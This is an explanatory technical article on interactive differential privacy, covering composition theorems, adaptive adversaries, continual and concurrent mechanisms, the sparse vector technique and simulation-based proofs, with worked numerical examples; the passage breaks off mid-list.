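# Interactive differential privacy: proving privacy when a mechanism's inputs depend on its earlier outputs

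## Differential privacy, composition and feedback

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the publication can reveal about any one of them. A system that meets the standard adds enough randomness to its results that one person's data have little effect on them. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced the idea in 2006 (journal version 2017). According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it. NIST finalized guidelines for evaluating such systems in 2025. Interactive differential privacy extends the standard from single publications to conversations, in which someone sends a system a series of messages and can choose each one after reading the earlier replies.

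*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a promise from whoever holds the data to each person in them that letting a study use their data will not affect them, whatever other information is available. In the book's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises a smoker's premiums. This is not a leak under differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

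Exact totals can reveal information about individuals, even when each total covers a large group. Dwork and Roth imagine two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it? Subtracting one answer from the other gives Mr X's status. This can also happen by accident. In an example from Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), an employer receives regular counts of how many staff are in cancer treatment, and notices that the count rose on the day a new employee started. Checking each question against earlier ones and refusing the dangerous ones does not solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal information, and it may be computationally infeasible to recognize every dangerous combination. Differential privacy instead adds noise to every answer and tracks how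 much the answers reveal together.

### The definition

A mechanism is a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ only in one person's data, which has two common formal definitions. In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021), neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2018), they have the same number of records and differ in the value of one. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing it and adding a new one, so a guarantee of ε under addition and removal becomes 2ε under replacement (*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy*, 2023).

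A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in M, and the definition requires no assumption about how the data arose. Since x and x′ can swap places, the bound holds in both directions.

The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can change the probability of any result by about 10% of its value. OpenDP's *Lecture 7: Composition* (2025), course slides from an open-source software project, gives 0.01 to 1 as the typical recommendation for ε. The parameter δ is an additive allowance for failure. It has to be far smaller, because a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition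 with ε = 0. Steinke suggests a δ of at most one in a million, while Murtagh and Vadhan mention 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ > 0.

The simplest mechanism that meets the definition is randomized response, which protects a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, the probability of a true answer is 3/4, and the respondent can run the mechanism by flipping two fair coins. If the first lands heads, they tell the truth; if it lands tails, the second coin picks the answer. A person whose true answer is yes then reports yes with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no reports yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3,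 which equals e^ε, and δ is zero.

Someone who thought a respondent had a 1% chance of being a "yes" should raise that to about 3% after hearing yes, and someone who started at 50% should raise it to 75%. The survey is still useful because the errors are predictable across many responses. If a fraction p of people are truly "yes", the expected share who report yes is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 respondents say yes, the estimate of p is 10%, with a standard error of a little under one percentage point.

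Counts are usually protected by adding Laplace noise, which is drawn from a symmetric distribution that peaks at zero and decays exponentially on both sides. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough for pure ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is negligible for a count of 50,000 but larger than a count of 10.

### Post-processing and composition

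Computing something from a mechanism's output alone cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022) state this post-processing rule in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is M followed by any randomized function of its output. The estimate of p above is an example, since it uses only the noisy answers. But if the computed result goes back to a system that still holds the raw data, and that system acts on it, the rule does not cover the next output, because producing it uses the data again.

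Composition theorems deal with repeated use. If the same respondent answers the same question twice, with fresh coins each time, a true "yes" produces two yeses with probability 9/16 and a true "no" with probability 1/16. The ratio has grown from 3 to 9, so ε has doubled from ln 3 to 2 ln 3. Basic composition generalizes this to k mechanisms. If each is (ε, δ)-differentially private, together they are (kε, kδ)-differentially private, and if the parameters differ, they add. The proof for pure privacy uses the mechanisms' independent randomness. The probability of a list of outputs is a product, and the ratio of two such products is at most e^(kε).

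The proof does not require the questions to be fixed in advance. Suppose the second question depends on the first answer. Each possible first answer determines a second mechanism, which is itself private. The probability of a pair of answers is the probability of the first times the conditional probability of the second given the first, and each factor satisfies its own bound whatever the first answer was.

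Steinke shows that for pure privacy no better rule than addition is possible in general. If one person affects all k counts in the same direction, some outputs really do reach the ratio e^(kε). But in Steinke's example they require all k noise values to be positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Advanced composition exploits this rarity. In exchange for an extra failure allowance δ′, k mechanisms with parameters (ε, δ) each are together (ε_total, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

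ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under the true dataset and under the other dataset. For randomized response, the loss is +ε when the output is more likely under the true dataset and −ε when it is more likely under the other. At ε = 0.1 these happen almost equally often, so the losses mostly cancel. Over 100 answers, the total loss averages about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1, although the worst case is 10. The square-root term in the formula accounts for the random variation around the average, and the other term accounts for the average itself.

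For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the square-root term is about 5.26 and the drift term about 1.05, so advanced composition gives a total of roughly 6.3, where basic composition gives 10. The corresponding factors e^ε are about 550 and 22,000. Both guarantees are weak, and a designer would normally lower ε for each answer until the total was around 1. With the same ε and δ′, basic composition gives the smaller total for up to 34 answers, but at 1,000 answers it gives 100 and advanced composition gives about 27. Murtagh and Vadhan report that the exact optimum for identical mechanisms was 30 to 40% lower than advanced composition in their numerical comparisons. When the parameters differ between mechanisms, they prove that computing the optimum exactly is almost certainly infeasible, and give an efficient algorithm that approximates it.

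Parallel composition applies when each person's data go to only one of the mechanisms. For example, a table might count the residents of each of 50 regions, with ε = 0.1 for every count and each resident in only one region. Adding or removing a person changes the input of a single count, so the whole table has ε = 0.1 rather than 50 × 0.1 = 5. If the mechanisms have different values of ε, the largest applies to their combined output.

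This rule depends on the choice of neighbours in a way that the other two do not. A replaced record can move from one region to another and change two counts at once, which doubles the total ε to 0.2. The guarantee can fail entirely if the individual mechanisms are private only under replacement. For example, a mechanism that publishes the exact size of its group has ε = 0, since replacing a record within the group never changes its size. But publishing the exact sizes of two groups reveals a person's move from one to the other. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) gives a formal counterexample for replacement neighbours. Parallel composition can also fail when earlier outputs influence who goes into which group.

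### When outputs influence later inputs

Privacy proofs call whoever sends the inputs an adversary. An oblivious adversary fixes all the inputs before the mechanism produces any output, while an adaptive adversary chooses each input after seeing all earlier outputs. The adaptive case matters even when nobody is hostile, because the adversary represents every way that published results can influence later inputs, including ordinary curiosity and automatic software.

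An analyst's questions are the most familiar inputs that depend on earlier outputs. For example, an analyst who sees an unusually high count of asthma cases in one town will ask about that town next. Vadhan and Wang give this adaptive questioning as a reason for defining privacy over an interaction rather than a single release.

The privacy budget can also depend on earlier outputs. An analyst who finds an answer too noisy may ask again with a larger ε. Murtagh and Vadhan's composition theorem lets an adversary choose each mechanism and pair of neighbouring datasets in response to earlier outputs, but it assumes the privacy parameters are fixed from the start.

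In machine learning, a privacy mechanism's inputs can depend on its earlier outputs even when the training examples never change. A common training method repeatedly computes a gradient from each example, which is an adjustment to the model, and adds noise to the gradients before updating the model. Denisov, McMahan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators on Adaptive Streams* that the gradients at each step depend on the current model, which is itself a product of the earlier noisy outputs.

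Finally, earlier outputs can affect who takes part. A health agency might use its first results to decide which clinic's patients to enrol in a second study. The model in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) allows for this by letting the adversary decide during the interaction which mechanism receives a given person's data.

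A small mechanism shows that a privacy proof for fixed inputs may give no protection once inputs can depend on earlier outputs. Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, describe it as a simplified version of a construction by Denisov and colleagues. The mechanism holds a sensitive dataset. It first publishes a random number, say 20 bits long, that is independent of the data. It then accepts inputs one at a time. If an input equals the published number, the mechanism outputs the whole dataset; otherwise it returns 0.

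The mechanism draws one of 2²⁰ (a little over a million) possible numbers at random, independently of the inputs. If an oblivious adversary fixes 1,000 inputs beforehand, the chance that any of them matches is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.001. The mechanism is therefore (0, 0.001)-differentially private for fixed inputs, and a longer number makes δ arbitrarily small: with 60 bits, δ falls below 10⁻¹⁵. But an adaptive adversary can read the number, send it back as the next input and receive the dataset with certainty, however long the number is.

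This example doesn't contradict the composition theorems, because they require each mechanism to use fresh randomness, and this one reuses the random number from its first step in every later step. If it drew a new, unpublished number for each input, the adversary would gain nothing by copying an old one, and basic composition would again give a total δ of about 0.001 over 1,000 inputs.

The example also requires δ > 0. Denisov and colleagues prove that a mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy on every fixed stream of inputs keeps the same ε when an adversary chooses the stream adaptively. This holds because pure privacy bounds the probability ratio for each output sequence separately. Once the adversary's random choices are fixed, each output sequence determines one input sequence, and the bound for that fixed stream applies. The argument does not extend to the additive allowance δ.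 Any fixed input matches with probability 2⁻²⁰, but the adaptive adversary can reply with a match to each of the 2²⁰ numbers, so the allowances add up to 1.

Even mechanisms without a contrived trapdoor can be approximately private for fixed streams but not for adaptive ones. Denisov and colleagues also construct examples that only add noise from a predetermined distribution to a function of the data. A proof of approximate privacy for an interactive system therefore has to compare everything an adaptive adversary sees on one dataset with everything it would see on a neighbouring one.

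## The formal definition of interactive differential privacy

A privacy proof that compares what an adversary sees on two datasets needs a model of how the adversary and the mechanism interact, including what each may do and what the adversary sees. Vadhan and Wang set out to study such a model in general in 2021. Researchers had already proved privacy for particular interactive mechanisms. In *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016), Barthe, Fong and colleagues had a computer check one such proof, in which they modelled the adversary as an outside procedure that the mechanism calls on each pass through a loop to get the next query.

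### Mechanism, adversary and view

An interactive mechanism is a randomized machine with memory. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, describe it by a single rule:

(s′, a) = M(s, q).

Here s is the machine's current state, meaning everything it has stored, and q is the incoming message. The machine randomly produces a new state s′ and an answer a. It sends out the answer and keeps the state private. At the start, the state is the dataset x. Later it may also hold past queries, a record of the privacy budget spent so far, or random noise saved for reuse. An ordinary non-interactive mechanism is the special case that gives one answer and stops.

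The adversary A is a machine of the same kind as the mechanism, but it starts with an empty state instead of a dataset. The adversary sends a query, the mechanism updates its state and answers, and the adversary updates its own state and sends another query, until one of them halts. Since the adversary can store the whole conversation, any query may depend on every earlier answer.

The adversary's view consists of its own coin flips r and the messages exchanged:

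View(A, M(x)) = (r, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …).

Vadhan and Wang include only the adversary's coins and the answers in the view. This is equivalent to including the queries as well, because anyone who has the adversary's program, its coins and the answers can compute the queries. The view must leave out the mechanism's coins and state, because an analyst who had the coins could subtract the noise.

A mechanism M is an (ε, δ)-differentially private interactive mechanism if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′, every adversary A and every set T of possible views,

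Pr[View(A, M(x)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[View(A, M(x′)) ∈ T] + δ.

This is the inequality for a single release, with the view in place of the output, so ε and δ cover the whole conversation, however long it runs. A mechanism that answers the same question forever, with fresh noise of the same size each time, cannot satisfy the definition for any finite ε and any δ below 1, because the adversary can remove the noise by averaging the answers.

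### The probability of a transcript

A two-round example shows where the data affect the conversation. Each dataset holds one person's answers to two questions, whether they smoke and whether they have asthma. Both answers are yes in x and no in x′. The mechanism answers each question by randomized response with ε = ln 3, so it gives the true answer with probability 3/4, independently each time. The adversary chooses its first question with a fair coin flip. If the reply is yes, it asks the other question next, and if the reply is no, it repeats the first.

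The probability of a transcript (q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) on dataset x is a product of four factors:

Pr[q₁] · Pr[a₁ | q₁; x] · Pr[q₂ | q₁, a₁] · Pr[a₂ | q₁, a₁, q₂; x].

Only the factors for the answers contain x. The adversary chooses its queries without access to the dataset, except through answers that are already part of the transcript. For the transcript in which the adversary asks about smoking, hears yes, asks about asthma and hears yes again, the numbers are:

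| Step | Depends on the data? | Probability on x | Probability on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary asks about smoking | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mechanism answers yes | Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Adversary asks about asthma | No | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanism answers yes | Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Whole transcript | | 9/32 | 1/32 |

The adversary's factors cancel, leaving a ratio of 9, or e^(2 ln 3). They cancel for each transcript, so adaptivity does not weaken pure differential privacy.

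When δ > 0, the adversary's factors do matter, because they affect the probability of the transcripts on which the mechanism fails. In the earlier trapdoor example, the mechanism fails when the adversary's query equals the published number. If the adversary copies that number, its query has a factor of 1 in every such transcript.

The factor for each answer is conditional on the queries and answers that precede it. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) defines an interactive system by these conditional distributions, which give the probability of each possible answer given the history and a new query. The definition can omit the mechanism's memory and coins because the history already contains all the information about them that bears on the next answer.

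Storing answers can greatly change a mechanism's privacy guarantee. Suppose the adversary asks about smoking twice and receives "no" both times. If the mechanism flips fresh coins for each answer, this transcript has probability 1/32 on x and 9/32 on x′, a ratio of 9. If the mechanism stores its first answer and repeats it, the probabilities are 1/8 and 3/8, a ratio of 3, because the second answer is certain to match the first. With stored answers, the total ε would still be ln 3 if the adversary asked about smoking 100 times, whereas adding ln 3 for every answer would give a bound of about 110.

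The sparse vector technique relies on this kind of memory. It reports which queries in a long series have answers above a threshold, and it compares many of them with the same noisy threshold. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* points out that an answer-by-answer analysis would give a total ε that grows in proportion to the number of queries, although the true total does not depend on that number. This is a good reason to put the bound on the complete view rather than on each step.

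### Why the definition covers every adversary

Whoever runs a query system rarely controls who uses it or what those users already know, and the definition places no limit on either. The adversary's program may have any facts built into it, including the full contents of both x and x′, so the only unknown is which of the two the mechanism holds.

Proofs also depend on this generality. Vadhan and Wang consider an analyst who alternates between two mechanisms, M and N, that hold the same dataset. To bound what M reveals, they treat the analyst and N together as one large adversary that talks to M. This combined adversary contains N and therefore contains the dataset, and its queries to M can depend on the data through N's answers. If M's guarantee held only against analysts who had never seen the data, the argument would stop there. (The same generality links the definition to protocols among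 several parties, where privacy against any coalition of all but one party means that each party's own behaviour is an interactive differentially private mechanism.)

The adversary's computing power is unlimited for similar reasons. A combined adversary has to do all the work that N does, however slow N is. When the protection comes from noise alone, it doesn't depend on some calculation being too hard for an attacker, so faster computers do not weaken it. Cryptographic protocols do depend on such an assumption, so researchers use computational versions of the definition for them.

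Covering every adversary sounds like a heavy burden for a proof, but Vadhan and Wang show that it is enough to consider deterministic ones. Suppose a randomized adversary breaks the guarantee for some set T, so that

Pr[View(A, M(x)) ∈ T] − e^ε · Pr[View(A, M(x′)) ∈ T] > δ.

The left-hand side is an average over the adversary's coin flips. If it exceeds δ, at least one sequence of coin flips gives a value above δ, and a deterministic adversary that uses that fixed sequence also breaks the guarantee. A proof can therefore treat the adversary as a fixed rule that turns past answers into the next query. The adversary's factors in the probability of a transcript are then all 0 or 1.

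### Interactive post-processing

Analysts rarely query a mechanism directly. Suppose a dashboard lets users ask for the average income in a town. For each request, it sends the mechanism two queries, one for total income and one for the number of residents, then divides the noisy total by the noisy count and shows the user the result. It might also store old results, or send a follow-up query when an answer looks too noisy.

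The ordinary post-processing rule does not apply here, because the dashboard sends further queries to a system that still holds the raw data. Haney and colleagues prove a version of the rule that does apply. They call a component such as the dashboard a "person-in-the-middle" mechanism. It receives a message labeled as coming from the user or the mechanism, updates its state, and sends a message to either one. It may exchange many messages with the mechanism before it replies to the user. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is M with any such component P in front of it.

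For any adversary A that talks to M through P, the proof again combines two machines into one adversary, A′, which runs A and P internally and talks to M directly. The guarantee for M covers every adversary, including A′. The view of A can be computed from the view of A′ by replaying the exchange between A and P and then deleting the messages between P and M. This computation acts on a finished view, so the ordinary post-processing rule applies, and the bound for A is no worse than the bound for A′.

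The dashboard's queries use some of the privacy budget, but the theorem means that they use no more than the total that M's guarantee already allows. The theorem requires P to start in a fixed state that does not depend on the data and to learn about the data only from M's answers. A dashboard that looked at the raw table to decide how many decimal places to show would not meet this condition.

### Data that change during the conversation

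So far, the dataset has stayed the same throughout the interaction. A continual mechanism starts with no data and receives messages that can be queries or updates, such as a new patient record or the deletion of an old one. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* compares this change to moving from a static data structure, which only answers queries, to a dynamic one, which also accepts updates.

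Changing data create a problem for the definition. It compares two neighbouring datasets, but if updates depend on earlier answers, neither dataset exists when the conversation begins. The paper's solution is to let the adversary write both versions as it goes along. The interaction becomes a game built around a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 from the start:

1. In each round the adversary sends a pair of messages (m⁰, m¹).
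2. A component called the verifier adds the pair to its list of all pairs so far and applies a verification function f to the list. If f rejects the list, the game ends.
3. If f accepts, a component called the identifier, which holds b, passes m⁰ to the mechanism when b = 0 and m¹ when b = 1. The mechanism never receives the other message.
4. The mechanism's answer goes back to the adversary unchanged.

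The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to f if, for every adversary, the views when b = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the usual inequality in both directions. Cryptographers have long tested encryption schemes similarly, by having an attacker submit pairs of messages and try to work out which message of each pair is being encrypted. Differential privacy also needs the verification function f, because it promises to hide only the difference between neighbouring datasets. Without f, the adversary could submit two completely different populations and use any useful statistic to tell them apart.

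Suppose a clinic publishes a noisy running total of its visits each day. On the first day, the adversary sends the pair (Ana visits, nobody visits). On the second day, after seeing the published total, it sends (Ben visits, Ben visits). Its choice of Ben rather than Carl may depend on that total. The model uses such choices to represent a public that reacts to published statistics. Other people's data may depend on earlier outputs in any way, as long as the data is the same in both entries of each pair.

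Different verification functions recover the settings that researchers had previously defined one by one:

| Setting | What f accepts |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, adaptive queries | The messages in the opening pair are neighbouring datasets, and every later pair is the same query twice |
| Changing data, protecting one event | Every message is an update, and at most one pair contains two different updates |
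| Changing data, protecting one user | Every message is an update, and all the differences between the two sequences belong to one person |
| Updates mixed with queries | The updates meet one of the conditions above for changing data, and any pair that includes a query has identical messages |

When the dataset is fixed, the mechanism acknowledges receiving it and then answers queries about it, which reproduces Vadhan and Wang's definition. The version that protects one event matches the earlier model of Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, in which the adversary picks a single "challenge" step and sends two different records at that step. Denisov and colleagues had extended that model to other kinds of neighbouring streams, but without queries.

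Protecting an event can be much weaker than protecting a user. If Ana visits the clinic on the first and third days, the streams with and without Ana differ in two places. A verification function for single events rejects the third day's pair, so the guarantee does not cover this comparison. The guarantee limits what the totals reveal about whether Ana came on a particular day, but it does not directly limit what they reveal about whether Ana is a patient.

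If nobody can visit more than k times, a weaker guarantee for users follows by changing one visit at a time. The single-event guarantee covers each change, which multiplies the probability ratio by at most e^ε, so k changes give a privacy parameter of kε. The failure allowance grows from δ to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), as Vadhan and Wang give for datasets that differ in k records. For three visits and ε = 0.1, the user's guarantee has ε = 0.3 and about 3.3 times the original δ.

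*On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) also lets both the data and the queries depend on earlier answers. In its model, however, a mechanism's next state depends on the dataset and the query but not on the randomness used to produce its last answer. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* notes that this restriction rules out reducing privacy loss by sharing noise between answers, as the sparse vector technique does.

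### Reduction to a single bit

The verifier, the identifier and the mechanism together form a single interactive mechanism in the original sense, with the adversary outside it. The combined mechanism's entire dataset is the bit b, with 0 and 1 as neighbours, no matter how long the stream is or how complicated the continual mechanism's rule for neighbours is. The continual mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to f exactly when the combined mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

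The parameters also limit how well an adversary can guess b. If b is a fair coin flip, an adversary that sees the whole interaction can guess it correctly with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). When δ is negligible, this bound is about 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. When δ = 0, the bound equals the probability that randomized response reports a bit truthfully. Vadhan and Wang prove that one randomized response to b is enough to simulate everything a purely private box sends.

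The verifier in the box causes no privacy loss. Its decision to continue or halt depends only on pairs that the adversary wrote, so the adversary could have predicted it. The identifier also sits between the adversary and the mechanism, but the theorem on interactive post-processing does not cover it, because the secret is which of two states the identifier starts in.

### What the view leaves out

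The guarantee covers only what the model includes in the view. Suppose a mechanism adds noise to a count but takes one millisecond for each matching record it finds. An analyst who times the reply at 5.000 seconds learns that exactly 5,000 records match, despite the noise in the answer. The formal definition does not cover this leak if answers consist only of numbers. If a designer extends the model to make the response time part of each answer, the mechanism fails the definition. One remedy is to delay every reply until a fixed time has passed.

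The view also excludes the mechanism's memory. An intruder who copies the stored state may obtain the dataset itself, and a leak of the stored noise alone would let an analyst remove that noise from the published answers.

The choice of neighbouring datasets sets another limit. If Ana infects Ben at the clinic, removing Ana also changes Ben's record, so the two streams differ in two people's data. A verification function that protects one user rejects that pair of streams. In this model, Ben's data can react to the published totals but not directly to Ana.

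A missing message can also reveal information. This cannot happen in the formal model, where each side replies in turn, but it can in real systems. Ghazi and colleagues give an example from Google's Chrome browser, which sends advertising companies encrypted reports about purchases that may have followed an ad. A company can sometimes link a report to a particular device using its arrival time and the unencrypted details attached to it. When a purchase matches no ad, the browser normally sends an empty report, but under some settings it sends nothing, and the company could infer that there was no match. Chrome delays some reports and occasionally sends fake empty ones to obscure this. Ghazi and colleagues could not prove a formal guarantee for these measures and left the case out of their analysis.

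## Querying several private systems in alternation

Suppose a health agency and a hospital group each run an interactive query system, and many of the same patients appear in both. An analyst asks the first system a question, uses the answer to choose a question for the second, and then returns to the first. The data stay fixed throughout. The designers have proved that each system is private on its own, but they have not proved that the two remain private when an analyst alternates between them.

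Vadhan and Wang call this arrangement concurrent composition. In their model, the analyst labels each query with the number of a mechanism, and only that mechanism receives it. The mechanisms use independent randomness and do not communicate, so the analyst is the only link between them. Results from cryptography gave Vadhan and Wang reason to doubt that privacy would hold under concurrent composition. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but standard versions lose this property when one prover runs several of them at the same time.

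### The sparse vector technique

The sparse vector technique is for analysts who have many queries and expect only a few large answers. Say an analyst wants to know which of 1,000 overlapping groups, such as smokers over 60 or city residents with asthma, contain more than 500 patients. The mechanism takes a threshold E (here 500), a limit c on the number of positive answers, and a parameter ε. A slightly simplified form of the version that Lyu uses works as follows:

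1. Draw Laplace noise ρ of scale 1/ε once, and store the noisy threshold E + ρ.
2. For each query f, draw fresh Laplace noise γ of scale c/ε.
3. Answer "above" if f(x) + γ ≥ E + ρ, and "below" otherwise.
4. Halt after c answers of "above".

The whole run is 3ε-differentially private, however many "below" answers it includes. The proof compares a run on x with a run on a neighbouring dataset x′ whose noisy threshold is higher by 1. One person changes each count by at most 1, so every query that was below the threshold on x is still below it on x′. Raising the threshold by 1 changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^ε, and this single factor accounts for all the "below" answers. An "above" answer stays above if its own noise rises by 2, to make up for the higher threshold and a possibly lower count. This changes the noise's probability density by a factor of at most e^(2ε/c)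 for each "above" answer, or e^(2ε) for all c of them.

With ε = 0.1 and c = 5, the total is 0.3. If the mechanism published its noisy threshold, each answer would be a separate release with privacy parameter ε/c = 0.02, and the bound for 1,000 answers would be 20. The low total depends on keeping the threshold secret, but a secret threshold also makes the answers depend on one another, so composition theorems that require fresh randomness for each release do not apply to the individual answers.

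An "above" answer doesn't give the size of the group, so the analyst asks a second mechanism for a noisy count. This mechanism answers up to c counting queries, adding Laplace noise of scale c/ε to each, and has a total privacy parameter of ε. The analyst then uses the noisy count to choose the next group to test.

Older versions of the sparse vector technique draw a new threshold after every "above". This splits the run into c short runs, each ending before the analyst asks for a count. The version described earlier is more accurate for the same privacy budget, but it uses one threshold until the end.

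### When no mechanism has finished

If the analyst finishes with one mechanism before starting the next, the usual proof by induction works, because each new mechanism starts with fresh randomness and its guarantee holds whatever happened before.

This argument fails when the analyst alternates between the mechanisms. Suppose the analyst plans to test smokers over 70 next if the noisy count for smokers over 60 exceeds 600, and smokers under 40 otherwise. If the count comes back as 612, the complete transcript of the sparse vector conversation shows that it exceeded 600. Given that transcript, the noisy count no longer has the distribution that the second mechanism's guarantee describes. This conditioning can double ε for a purely private mechanism, and it can invalidate an approximate guarantee because the transcript may show that a rare failure has occurred.

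A mechanism's guarantee covers its whole conversation and need not divide among the answers, so treating each answer as a separate step does not help either. For example, a mechanism might, with probability δ, announce in its first answer that it will publish the dataset in its second. It is (0, δ)-differentially private overall, but after the announcement the rest of the conversation has no privacy. A proof that takes the worst case over all histories therefore gives no useful bound.

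### Changing the data one mechanism at a time

Vadhan and Wang first avoid the problem with their combined adversary, which consists of the analyst and all mechanisms but one. The proof changes the dataset from x to x′ in one mechanism at a time. For two mechanisms, let p(u, v) be the probability that the analyst's view falls in a set T when the first holds u and the second holds v. Then

p(x, x) ≤ e^ε · p(x′, x) + δ

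≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p(x′, x′) + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · p(x′, x′) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

When δ = 0, the values of ε add up. In the example above, the sparse vector mechanism has parameter 3ε and the counts have ε, so the total is 4ε, or 0.4. Lyu uses the same sum for the "guess-and-check" algorithm. A user submits a query with a guess at its answer, a sparse vector mechanism tests whether the guess is far off, and a Laplace mechanism supplies a corrected value if it is. The original privacy proof for the sparse vector mechanism did not cover later queries that depend on those corrected values. According to Lyu, this problem seems to have been overlooked in an earlier analysis of a similar algorithm.

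When δ > 0, the bound is poor. The second δ appears inside the first inequality, where it is multiplied by e^ε, and these factors accumulate with each further mechanism. For k mechanisms, δ grows by the same formula as for datasets that differ in k records. At ε = 0.1, the total is about 16δ for 10 mechanisms and 209,000δ for 100, whereas basic composition of one-shot releases gives 10δ and 100δ. The argument also counts the full ε for every mechanism, so it cannot give the square-root improvement of advanced composition.

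### Simulating a conversation from one random draw

A second proof gives the same bounds as for one-shot releases. It fixes two neighbouring datasets, x₀ and x₁, and lets a hidden bit b determine which one the mechanism holds. It then aims to reproduce the mechanism's entire interaction from a single noisy report of b.

Vadhan and Wang did this for pure privacy. They construct two interactive systems, T₀ and T₁, that do not use b. For a given list of queries, let p₀(a) and p₁(a) be the probabilities that the mechanism gives the list of answers a on x₀ and x₁. T₀ gives those answers with probability

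(e^ε · p₀(a) − p₁(a)) / (e^ε − 1),

and T₁ uses the same formula with p₀ and p₁ swapped. The simulation applies randomized response to b, then runs T₀ if the result is 0 and T₁ if it is 1.

For example, suppose ε = ln 3 and a mechanism answers yes with probability 0.6 on x₀ and 0.3 on x₁. By the formula, T₀ gives a yes with probability 0.75 and T₁ with probability 0.15. If b = 0, randomized response selects T₀ with probability 3/4, so the probability of a yes is 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.15 = 0.6, matching the mechanism's probability on x₀. If b = 1, the weights swap and the probability is 0.3, matching x₁.

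Pure privacy guarantees that p₁(a) is at most e^ε · p₀(a), so the formula never produces a negative probability. Summing over the possible last answers gives the same formula for the shorter conversation, so T₀ and T₁ can answer each query before the next one arrives. They also work for every adversary, which matters because queries to one mechanism may depend on answers from the others.

Approximate privacy needs a version of randomized response that sometimes reveals b outright:

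| Output | Probability if b = 0 | Probability if b = 1 | Value if b = 0, for ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.01 | Value if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly 0" | δ | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | 0.7425 | 0.2475 |
| 1 | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | 0.2475 | 0.7425 |
| "Certainly 1" | 0 | δ | 0 | 0.01 |

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath showed in 2015 that one call to this mechanism is enough to reproduce any one-shot (ε, δ)-differentially private release. Vadhan and Wang conjectured that the same is true of interactive mechanisms. They generated more than 10,000 random two-round mechanisms with one-bit messages, and a linear program found a simulation for each of them.

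Lyu proved the conjecture in 2022. The proof splits the mechanism's behaviour on x_b into three parts:

- with probability δ, run a failure system F_b, which may reveal b;
- with probability (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε), run T_b;
- with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), run T₁₋b.

The hard part is constructing F₀ and F₁. In a one-shot release, the failures come from outputs whose probability on one dataset is more than e^ε times their probability on the other, and the total excess is at most δ. In a conversation, the excess that follows an answer depends on questions the analyst has not yet asked.

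Lyu therefore works backwards from the last round and computes, for each partial conversation, the largest excess that any further questions could produce. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the first answer is yes or no. If the worst questions after a yes produce an excess of 0.006 and the worst after a no produce 0.004, the construction reserves those amounts. They cannot add up to more than 0.01, because an adversary could then break the mechanism's guarantee by asking the worst questions after either answer.

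A forward pass then distributes all of δ among the possible answers, round by round. Each answer receives at least its reserved amount, but little enough that the rest of the mechanism's behaviour remains purely private. Lyu then removes the failures and applies Vadhan and Wang's formula to what remains.

The simulation extends to k mechanisms in three steps:

1. Call approximate randomized response on b once for each mechanism, with that mechanism's ε and δ.
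2. Use each result to choose F₀, F₁, T₀ or T₁ for the corresponding mechanism.
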